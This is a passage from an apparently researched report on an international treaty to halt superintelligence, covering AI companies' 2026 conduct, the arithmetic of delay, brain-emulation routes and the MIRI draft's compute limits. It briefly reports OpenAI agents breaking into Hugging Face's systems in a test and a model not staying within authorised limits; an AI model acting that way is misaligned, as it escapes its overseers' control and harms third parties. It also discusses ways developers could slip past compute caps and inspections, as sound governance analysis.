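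Anthropic's lobbying is mixed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Mowshowitz, discusses a draft federal bill that the company shared with Congress, which would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, objected that the bill would make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a company's AI system. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied by listing costly decisions the company had made, including supporting a Californian safety law and controls on chip exports, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. These decisions are compatible with opposing a treaty, because export controls slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors, while a halt would stop Anthropic too.

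AI companies also fear losing customers. OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September, and it soon took about 13% of the business spending on AI that the payments company Ramp tracks, compared with about 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable. Amodei called for the industry to slow down on 12 September. Within days, The Standard's sources said that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter Astra, and on 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5.

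A company also bears only part of the harm its AI could cause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so nearly all the harm would fall on other people, the problem Catalini and colleagues describe.

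### What companies did in 2026

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for handling dangerous models. In June, two of its staff published a report arguing that the world should keep the option of slowing down. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, they wrote that Anthropic would pause only if its leading competitors verifiably did so too.

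In July, employees of AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed. An endorsement is easy to give, but it makes it awkward for a company to argue later that nobody in the industry wants to slow down.

OpenAI gave up more by delaying its work. During a test in July, a group of its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It paused training again in September after more trouble with agents. Reuters reported that it had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

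These were real sacrifices for a company in a close race. But OpenAI stopped because particular systems had misbehaved, and it intended to resume once it had better safeguards. It accepted no limit on how capable its future models could be.

Amodei went further in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the companies to coordinate their pace, and governments to cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Amodei argued that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. He was asking for a slow-down, a much smaller request than the halt of perhaps decades in the MIRI draft.

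Three days later Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. A treaty would be unnecessary if every company could be relied on to wait when it should, but a single delay at Meta doesn't show that they can.

In November, METR, a nonprofit evaluator that Anthropic had invited to examine its internal data, found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic did delay training one powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not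 slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI can take over the work of improving AI.

### Would companies block a treaty or welcome one?

Anthropic may want restraint but be unwilling to practise it alone, or it may offer to pause if everyone else does only because nobody expects that to happen. Its conduct is consistent with either explanation, and it would make the same speeches in both cases. Its response to proposals for binding rules with inspectors would be better evidence of its intentions.

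Anthropic's decision to let METR in is modest evidence of good faith, but the company redacted much of the report. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. This worry is reasonable, and it would be much greater if the inspectors came from a rival state.

Careful companies have a commercial reason to want common rules. Anthropic told investors that a serious accident with anyone's advanced AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation for the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic could therefore be hurt by a rival's carelessness, and only a rule that binds the rival can prevent that.

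A treaty would remove a company's fear of losing customers to a competitor that kept going. It would not pay for Anthropic's fixed contracts or produce the growth its investors expect. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI might therefore support a slowdown of a year or two but oppose a halt lasting decades, while Meta might oppose both.

Governments could buy off some of the opposition by taking over contracts that companies cannot cancel. The $441 billion that Tully counted for Anthropic is less than 2% of America's annual output. The country could afford that in an emergency, but other companies would ask for the same help. Compensating shareholders for losing trillions of dollars in expected gains would be much harder to afford or justify.

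After the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident its systems were safe, and would not "bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The founders' votes make this promise more credible than it would be at an ordinary company. But Anthropic would decide when it was confident enough, and one purpose of a treaty would be to take that decision away from companies.

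### How many lives a delay would cost

Amodei has also spoken of losing his father to a disease that later became curable. Anyone in that position has a reason other than profit to want faster progress, and a treaty's supporters need to address that reason.

About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's 8 billion. If a safe ASI would end all deaths, 0.75% of the people alive would die during a year's delay, while extinction would kill all of them. Counting only people alive today, the delay would save as many lives on average as it loses if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points, for instance from 10% to 9.25%. The exact figure is slightly lower, because an earlier ASI would have saved the people who died during the delay only if it had turned out to be safe.

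Amodei has estimated a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity. On those figures, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it removed 3% to 7.5% of the danger. That seems achievable if safety researchers use the time well, though nobody knows how fast their work reduces the risk.

Long halts are much harder to justify in this way. About 15% of the people alive today would die during a twenty-year halt. If the risk from ASI is 15%, the halt would save as many people as died during it only if it removed the risk completely. If the risk is 5%, the longest halt that could break even is less than seven years.

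The results depend heavily on what ASI would do and on who counts:

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| ASI ends all deaths, and only people alive today count | 0.75 points |
| ASI prevents a third of deaths | 0.25 points |
| ASI gives each person ten more years of life | 0.15 points |
| ASI ends all deaths, and people born in the next century count too | 0.29 points |
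| ASI ends all deaths, and 100 billion future people count too | 0.06 points |

The third row compares years of life lost. A year's delay would deprive 60 million people of ten years each, while extinction would deprive 8 billion people of about 50 years each: the 40 they might otherwise expect plus the extra ten. The fourth row is based on 130 million births a year.

The time needed to test and distribute new cures affects the number of deaths caused by delaying ASI less than one might think. If a year's delay makes every cure arrive a year later, it still causes a year's worth of deaths, but those deaths happen later.

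### Bostrom on the future and the present

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written influential papers that support opposite conclusions about delay. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) conservatively estimates that each second of delay in settling the surrounding galaxies forgoes more than 100 trillion potential lives. This might seem to imply that anyone who wants as much happiness as possible should hurry.

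Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should put safety first. The galaxies will last for billions of years, so a halt of a few decades would waste only a tiny fraction of what they could support, whereas extinction would waste all of it. By this reasoning, since one per cent of a billion years is ten million years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

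Many philosophers reject the premise. They think it is good to make people happy but that nobody is wronged by never having been born. Bostrom acknowledged in the same paper that if only existing people matter, speed becomes important too, because they will not live long enough to benefit from a slow approach.

In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), David Thorstad accepts that future people matter but disputes how much value reducing extinction risk would add. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, it can expect to survive only about four more centuries, and eliminating this century's risk would add just one century's worth of value on average. Reducing the risk now has astronomical value only if the risk later becomes very small and stays small. Some people expect this because a safe ASI could protect humanity from other threats, but it is an extra assumption.

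Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only people alive today, and compares building ASI to a dangerous operation on a patient who will die without it. People alive today can expect to live about 40 more years on average. If ASI could keep everyone as healthy as people are at about 20, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. Building it would then increase expected lifespan unless the chance of it killing everyone exceeded 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is about 40 years.

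This number compares building ASI now with never building it, a choice that a treaty would seldom involve. If people can wait, they should ask whether the safety gained from another year of waiting outweighs what is lost by the delay. Bostrom goes on to consider this question.

The argument for a long halt is strongest when safety research makes steady but not quick progress. Suppose the initial risk is 20% and each year of waiting does as much harm as adding 0.75 percentage points of risk. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the first year of waiting lowers the risk by 2 points, and waiting remains worthwhile for about ten years. If research halves the risk each year, waiting is worthwhile for only four years. If it removes only 3% a year, the first year lowers the risk by 0.6 points, which is less than the harm from waiting, so it is better not to wait at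 all.

For many of the cases he considers, Bostrom recommends developing the system quickly until it is nearly ready, then pausing briefly before full use. Researchers would learn most at that stage because they could study the real system. Scher and colleagues would stop much earlier because they fear that waiting until then would be too late. Bostrom's plan also gives rivals the strongest motive to cheat, because everyone would be pausing when they were close to finishing.

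His argument also faces an objection about fairness. In rich countries, a 20-year-old has roughly a 0.1% chance of dying within the year, and an 80-year-old about 5%. On the same assumptions, the younger person should want a year's delay if it cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, while the older one should want it only if it cuts the risk by 5 points. Averaging across ages hides this conflict, and most political leaders are much closer to 80 than to 20. People also care what happens to their children and their country after they die, so many would refuse to gamble with everyone's life even if the gamble raised their own life expectancy.

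### Jones on growth and extinction

Faster growth would relieve poverty and pay for medicine. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk that growth would justify. In his simplest model, AI raises incomes by 10% a year while people use it, but each year of use carries a 1% risk of extinction. Society decides when to switch AI off and keeps the income gained by then.

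Another year of use is worthwhile if growth divided by risk (10 here) exceeds the value of a year of life, measured in years of spending. Jones puts that value at about 6 in the United States today. The value rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and need extra money less.

The answer depends on how fast the value rises. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, the value reaches 10 after 40 years, when people would be about 55 times richer and would have run a 33% risk of extinction. If the benefit of extra income fades faster (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), they should stop after four and a half years, having run a risk of about 4%. In that case, even unlimited wealth would justify a one-off risk of at most one in seven.

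Medical progress changes the result more than wealth does. Jones finds that if AI also halved the death rate, even these cautious people would accept roughly a one in four chance of extinction, because they would be risking their lives for longer lives rather than for money. Most of the humanitarian case for moving quickly therefore depends on medicine.

The simple model assumes a fixed annual risk. This is a serious limitation for anyone considering a treaty, because the main reason for a halt is that waiting could make AI safer. Jones partly addresses this in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), which finds that spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing the danger can be justified even if future generations are given no weight. Such spending could accompany a halt or make a shorter one sufficient.

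Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that faster technological progress can reduce risk. If each year at a dangerous level of technology adds risk, faster progress means fewer dangerous years. It also makes societies richer, and richer societies are willing to pay more for safety. This argument works well for dangers that persist over time, such as those from keeping risky models in use. It works less well if the danger comes from each new and more capable model, because going faster does not reduce the number of models that have to turn out safe.

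### How much medicine needs more general AI

All these calculations count the medical benefits a halt would delay as a disadvantage of halting. But a treaty could exempt specialised medical systems, some of which already help patients.

In Sweden, researchers in the MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary breast screening or to screening supported by an AI system that can only read mammograms. In the 2025 results, AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers and left radiologists with 44% fewer scans to read. In the 2026 follow-up results, 1.55 cancers per thousand women appeared between screenings in the AI group, compared with 1.76 in the other group. This showed that AI-supported screening was no worse than ordinary screening, and it may have been better.

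Specialised AI can also find drugs. Insilico Medicine used it to choose a biological target and design a drug, rentosertib, for a fatal lung disease. In a 2025 trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The trial was small and mainly tested safety. Insilico had chosen the drug by early 2021, so preparing and running human trials took over four years. Even a much more intelligent AI could not remove the wait to see whether patients got better.

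General models also have advantages, particularly in connecting ideas from different fields. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (2025) describes a Google system, built on its general-purpose Gemini model, that suggested existing drugs for a type of leukaemia, some of which stopped cancer cells growing in the laboratory. The system also proposed an explanation of how genes spread between bacteria that matched an unpublished discovery, although the discoverers had already published related work. A halt need not take such tools away, because researchers could keep using existing models.

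A halt would postpone the contribution of models better than today's. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicted that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He accepted that experiments and clinical trials would limit the pace, but expected AI to run many more of them at once and to invent better methods. If he is right, specialised tools are a poor substitute for such AI, especially in treating ageing, which involves many processes throughout the body. The figure of 0.75% assumes that ASI would stop people ageing, which no AI system has yet shown it can do.

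It is therefore very uncertain how much of the benefit needs more general AI, but some of it does not. If specialised systems and existing models could eventually prevent half the deaths that ASI would, and just as soon, a year's halt that exempted them would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.38 percentage points instead of 0.75.

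## Brain research as a route to machine intelligence

A treaty that exempted medical AI would still have to deal with brain research. Doctors need to understand brains to treat them, but the same knowledge could help somebody build a machine that thinks. Engineers might copy the rules by which brains learn, reproduce a whole brain in software, or make chips that work like nerve tissue. They might also compute with living neurons grown in a dish, or connect computers to people's brains.

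Only the first of these has contributed much to machine intelligence so far. The others matter because a halt might last decades, and because inspectors who only counted AI chips and measured training runs might not notice them.

### Mapping the wiring

Brains compute by passing signals between neurons across junctions called synapses, and a connectome is a map of these connections. To make one, researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. AI software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people then correct its mistakes, a step called proofreading.

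*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presents the connectome of an adult female fruit fly. The map, known as FlyWire, contains 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. Previously, the only adult animal mapped completely was a worm with about 300 neurons. FlyWire largely matched an earlier map of part of another fly's brain, so researchers can probably learn a good deal about flies in general from one map. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's.

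Mammal brains are much harder to map. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes the MICrONS project's map of about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's brain. Cutting the block into nearly 28,000 slices took 12 days of round-the-clock supervision, and photographing them with five microscopes took about six months. The block contains more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. The team had first recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, so researchers can compare what a neuron does with what it connects to.

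That block is about 0.2% of a mouse brain, and by early 2025 people had proofread only about 2% of its neurons, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). The report estimates that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. One AI system reportedly makes proofreading 84 times faster on high-quality images. If the whole cost of mapping fell 84-fold, which is optimistic, a human connectome would cost about $100 billion, or a seventh of what four American technology companies planned to invest in 2026.

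The images would also fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, compared with a world total of roughly 16 zettabytes of digital storage in 2025. Compression might shrink the images by a factor of up to 128.

### From a map to a working brain

A connectome does not show what the neurons do. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs as a brain, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal processes. A language model trained on somebody's diary might imitate the writer convincingly, but if you asked it about a childhood memory that was not in the diary, it would probably invent an answer. A faithful emulation would either remember or say that it did not.

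To build an emulation, researchers need recordings of neurons at work as well as a map. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's individual neurons at once. The nearest attempts covered about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and half the neurons in a worm. Because light scatters in brain tissue, no foreseeable method could record more than 90% of a mouse's neurons, let alone a person's.

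Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want to learn from small animals how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its connections and molecules, and then apply what they learn to mammals. But electron microscopes reveal little about the molecules. Existing models also mostly leave out the chemicals that change how whole circuits behave. Nobody knows which details an emulation could do without.

Models based on the fly connectome have correctly predicted how neurons respond during feeding and grooming. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) also covers the fly's nerve cord. If wiring can produce simple behaviour without training, emulations may need less biological detail than pessimists expect, although a fly's reflexes are far simpler than human reasoning.

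In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) have already simulated as many neurons as a human brain has, running 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. This is a considerable feat of computing, but it does not emulate any particular person's brain. The program used brain scans to set roughly how many neurons went where and which regions were connected, then drew the individual connections at random. The synapses never change, so the simulated brain cannot learn. The program also saves memory by regenerating connections from a random seed whenever it needs them. This would not work for a particular person's brain, because the emulation would have to store the real connections.

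Forecasts of when emulation might arrive are unreliable. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a research roadmap, considers a coarse digital twin of a mouse brain feasible within five years and a functional twin of a human brain feasible in about twenty, but a "twin" might fall well short of an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives a 50% chance of emulation by 2064, but its attribution of that figure to a 2008 roadmap looks doubtful. It also points out that emulation faces different obstacles from machine learning, so a treaty that stopped one might hardly slow the other.

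An emulation of an ordinary person would be an AGI, not an ASI. But its owner could copy it and, if the hardware allowed, run the copies faster than a living brain. Ten thousand emulated computer scientists working without sleep might then build an ASI.

### Does AI need neuroscience?

Artificial neural networks began as simplified models of networks of biological neurons. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed one in 1943, and Frank Rosenblatt introduced a trainable version, the perceptron, in 1957. Designers of image-recognition networks later borrowed ideas from studies of the visual cortex.

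Sceptics reply that modern AI owes little to neuroscience. Developers train neural networks by backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error so that the weight can be adjusted. Many neuroscientists doubt that brains do this. Google researchers working on machine translation introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. In a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that exploit more computation have repeatedly beaten methods based on people's ideas of how minds work.

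Recently, AI has helped brain research more than brain research has helped AI. Connectome projects depend on AI to trace neurons, and *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* used a neural network to model the MICrONS mouse's neurons and relate their activity to their structure.

The sceptics are probably right about the past decade, and a treaty should not treat every neuroscientist as an AI developer. They are less convincing about the future. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by adolescence, whereas large language models train on trillions, so brains clearly do something that engineers have not reproduced. Engineers could benefit from finding out what it is without emulating a whole brain. A single good idea about how people learn from so few examples might be enough, and it could be published in an ordinary scientific paper.

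### Brain-like chips and living tissue

An ordinary chip spends much of its time and energy moving data between its memory and its processors. Neuromorphic chips, which imitate nerve tissue, keep memory beside each processing unit, and each unit does most of its work when a signal arrives. *The role of neuromorphic principles in the future of biomedicine and healthcare* (2026) reports that a group at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States has put a preliminary version of the fly connectome on Loihi, Intel's experimental neuromorphic chip.

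These chips lack a good way to train large models. AI companies have invested heavily in ordinary accelerators, so they have little reason to switch unless the savings are very large. Medical demand may still drive the technology's development. An earlier workshop report, also called *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), lists implantable medical devices as a market for it and includes neuromorphic brain stimulators among its five-year aims, but describes such aims as possibly too optimistic.

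Other researchers compute with real neurons. In a 2022 experiment known as DishBrain, Brett Kagan and colleagues grew about 800,000 human and mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected them to the video game Pong. The electrodes indicated where the ball was, and the neurons' firing moved the paddle. The neurons received a predictable signal when the paddle hit the ball and a random one when it missed. The rallies became longer within five minutes.

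This is learning of a sort, but the culture had roughly a hundred-thousandth as many neurons as a human brain and played Pong badly. Larger pieces of tissue need something like a blood supply to stay alive, and nobody knows how to teach them anything complicated. This route to ASI looks remote.

### Brain–computer interfaces

Brain–computer interfaces use electrodes to pick up brain signals, and software converts those signals into commands. In the PRIME trial, run by Elon Musk's company Neuralink, three people with quadriplegia each received an implant with 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads inserted by a robot. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the participants had lived with the implants for over 670 days between them and used them for over 4,900 hours. They could move a cursor by thought at up to 8 bits per second.

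The figures come from Neuralink, and a trial with three participants and no comparison group cannot show how often the implant would work. In one participant, some of the threads pulled back after surgery, and the company had to change its software to compensate. Still, participants would not have used the implant for six or seven hours a day unless they found it useful.

The implant restores an ability most people already have, since anyone with working hands can use a mouse to get much the same access to a computer. To make people superhuman, an implant would have to carry far more information in both directions, and nobody knows how to write a complicated thought into a brain. Vinge expected making people superhuman this way to be easier than building a superhuman machine, but so far he appears to have been wrong.

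### Patients and public money

It would be hard to stop this research because much of the money comes from people who want to treat disease. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began BRAIN CONNECTS, a $150 million programme that funds 11 projects to develop tools for mapping brains. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* lists the American institutes for mental health and for neurological disorders and stroke among its funders. Feng and colleagues propose using their simulation to study epilepsy and neurodegeneration, the kind of damage that causes dementia. The largest piece of human brain mapped at this resolution came from a patient having surgery for epilepsy.

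MICrONS, short for Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks, was also meant to improve machine learning. Its sponsor was IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies. But the project produced a single dataset, which is as useful to a doctor as to an AI developer. Anyone can download it, as they can FlyWire, so a treaty could not undo the release of either.

Cutting public funds might not stop the work either. A $33 million Harvard-led project to map part of the mouse hippocampus seems to have suffered when NIH priorities changed in 2025, but the technical work apparently continued without NIH support.

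The mapping of whole mammalian brains may be easier to control. Photographing a whole mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 of the most advanced microscopes. Photographing a human brain would take thousands, in a facility the size of a semiconductor factory. A treaty could therefore permit maps of fly brains and small blocks of tissue but require a licence to map an entire human brain. Kurzweil wanted this kind of fine-grained limit, and patients would probably lose little by it for many years.

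### How much computing a brain does

Estimates of the brain's computing power also offer a way to check whether a treaty's compute threshold is low enough. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software.

Carlsmith mainly estimated how much arithmetic it would take to model what neurons do. In a simple version, a brain has 100 trillion synapses, each passes on about one signal a second, and a computer needs ten operations to reproduce each signal's effect. Multiplying these gives 10¹⁵ operations a second. Other reasonable inputs give 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. He also compared parts of the visual system with artificial networks that do similar jobs, and used the brain's energy consumption to set an upper limit. He thought it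 less than 10% likely that a machine would need more than 10²¹ operations a second, but he described all these numbers as back-of-the-envelope calculations about which experts disagree.

Thirty years is about 950 million seconds, so a brain that does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second does about 10²⁴ FLOP by age 30. The MIRI draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP. A machine that learned as efficiently as a person might therefore acquire an adult's abilities with about the maximum amount of training computation the draft allows.

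| Brain's processing, FLOP per second | Total over 30 years, FLOP | Compared with the MIRI draft's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | One hundredth |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | About equal |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 100 times |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | A million times |

This would not take much hardware. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak, so sixteen of them could do 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. Chips rarely run at their peak, so five years is more realistic.

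The comparison assumes that all of a person's learning happens after birth, but evolution gave the brain a structure that makes learning easier. Designers would have to supply that structure or spend more computation finding it. The comparison also assumes that arithmetic is the bottleneck. Carlsmith deliberately set aside memory and the speed of moving data, which can matter more. The simulation by Feng and colleagues sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, about 1% of its processors' theoretical maximum.

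The largest assumption is that somebody finds software as efficient as the brain, which nobody has yet done. On this estimate, training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as a person's brain performs in its first thirty years, and the model still fell short of AGI. The MIRI draft's limit therefore looks reasonably safe with today's methods. But if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a method that needed a thousand times the permitted computation would come within the limit in a little over six years. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the treaty controls research into better algorithms.

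Scher and colleagues could lower the limit to 10²², the bottom of Carlsmith's plausible range. This would leave more room for error but also forbid many more models that are useful and probably harmless.

### What a ban would cover

One draft treaty forbids states from developing artificial superintelligence "by any means" or carrying out activities that materially advance toward it. "By any means" is broad enough to cover any technology, so most of the legal doubt concerns what counts as "artificial" and what counts as an advance. Limits on chips and training would miss much of what the treaty's wording covers.

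| Route | Would a ban "by any means" cover it? | What a limit on AI chips and training could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rules from brains | Yes, once somebody uses them to build ASI; basic research is arguable | The discovery itself, and any training it makes cheap enough |
| Whole brain emulation | Yes, if it leads to superhuman ability | The scanning, and emulations on general-purpose processors |
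| Brain-like chips | Yes | Chips whose work FLOP measures poorly |
| Cultured neural tissue | Probably, but the treaty should say so | Everything except the attached computers |
| Brain–computer interfaces | Probably not, since a person with an implant is not an AI | Nearly everything |

The gap for implants matters less than it seems, because the ban would still apply if people with implants tried to build an ASI.

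An emulation could escape a training threshold because its abilities would come from the scanned brain, not from training. Chip inspectors might still notice it. Based on the memory requirements that Zanichelli and colleagues give for mouse neurons, simulating 86 billion neurons would take 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, the memory of several thousand top AI chips. But the LineShine supercomputer, which fills a national supercomputing centre, uses general-purpose ARM processors, so a treaty that counted only specialised AI chips would miss a machine of that kind. Drafters could fix this by counting large computers of every type. A mouse emulation would need only four to seven AI chips and would probably still escape notice, but it would pose little threat.

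Learning rules are the more serious gap. Emulation would need a microscope factory that inspectors could visit, but a better learning rule needs a few clever people and enough chips to test it. A neuroscientist studying memory loss might discover one without any interest in AI, and once she published it, every AI developer could read it.

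## What a treaty would forbid

A treaty that limited only chips would not cover that neuroscientist's paper, so the MIRI draft, the fullest of the published proposals, restricts research as well as computing. Scher and colleagues call the draft's numbers guesses that need more study, but the numbers are precise enough to show what a halt would and would not stop.

### The limits in the MIRI draft

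The draft bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A run at that limit would cost around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. A developer who wants to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must report the run beforehand, submit the code and let inspectors examine the data. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing, and the treaty's technical staff can pause it if the model shows worrying abilities. Runs below 10²² FLOP don't need permission.

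The draft treaty sets a separate limit for models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and released many of them for anyone to download. No government could collect every copy, so the draft lets people keep using these models but bans training them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

The draft treaty would require any group of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s to be in a declared site that inspectors can visit. On fairly optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a developer cheating with a small unmonitored cluster would struggle to train a forbidden new model. Retraining an old model would be much easier, because the same chips could reach 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks. The draft does not say clearly whether several smaller runs on the same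 model add up, so a developer might claim the right to exceed the limit by splitting the training into smaller runs.

The draft exempts some specialised AI. Its technical staff can authorise larger training runs for medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety evaluations and other uses they consider safe, but either the United States or China can veto an exemption. Another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, gives the decision to a council of 15 states, which would need a two-thirds majority. Medical researchers might prefer the second arrangement because no single government could block their work.

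It is easy to exempt a system that only reads mammograms, but harder to exempt "scientific discovery", which the MIRI draft lists among the permitted applications of AI research. An AI that was good at discovery in every science would be good at AI research too. The draft permits only work that does not advance general cognitive abilities, and officials would have to decide case by case which work qualifies.

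Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent ASI if states adopted it today, though they concede that the political will does not exist. They wrote this in November 2025 and repeated it in conference proceedings in July 2026, but the claim has probably become weaker. The draft concentrates on training because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. Models are much more capable now, and a halt would leave the latest ones running. Inspectors might then have to check what existing models were working on, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than checking whether anyone is training a new one.

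### Why proposed limits differ a thousandfold

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also bans models above 10²⁴ FLOP. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by Future of Life Institute co-founder Anthony Aguirre, sets the limit a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues for a threshold but doesn't clearly choose one, though it mentions figures that regulatory proposals often use.

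| Proposal | Bans training above | Oversight starts at | Limit on hardware or speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for further training of existing models) | 10²² FLOP | Inspection of sites above 16 H100-equivalents, or 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second |
| Miotti | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | States report large sites, with no figure given |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No figure of their own | 10²⁵ FLOP, as a commonly cited figure | 10²⁰ FLOP per second, also as a commonly cited figure |
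| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | No model may run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second |

Most of the difference comes from how close to ASI each author would let developers get. According to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), developers trained the leading models of 2025 with roughly 10 to 100 times 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would therefore push developers well below the 2025 frontier, while Aguirre would let them go 10 to 100 times beyond it. He wants to prevent full AGI and superintelligence but allow AI that competes with human experts, under strict safety rules and legal liability.

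MIRI chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation an ASI needs. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where it is sensible to brake hard. It also expected that models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would improve in the one or two years before a treaty took effect. It admits that the limit is still a gamble, because 10²⁴ FLOP might already be enough to train an ASI.

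A low limit is harder to police because more organisations can afford to break it. At the price MIRI assumes for compute, many universities and small companies could pay for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, while one of 10²⁷ would cost around a billion dollars, which very few organisations could spend unnoticed. MIRI accepts that a higher limit would be easier to monitor but is more concerned about setting it too high.

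The effect of a cap also depends on when it is imposed. *Taking control* (2023) proposed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP too, and described it as around the size of ChatGPT. In 2023 such a cap would have kept AI roughly where it was, but by 2025 it would have reversed two years of growth. Miotti's treaty would be especially disruptive now because it forbids possessing and using models above the limit as well as building them. It would shut down most of today's best chatbots, which the MIRI draft would leave running.

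A treaty must also define its unit of computation carefully. Miotti defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, but most developers now train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a company could argue that its training hardly counted under that definition. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by counting operations in whatever format the developer uses, or their 16-bit equivalent if that is higher.

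### How better algorithms erode a limit

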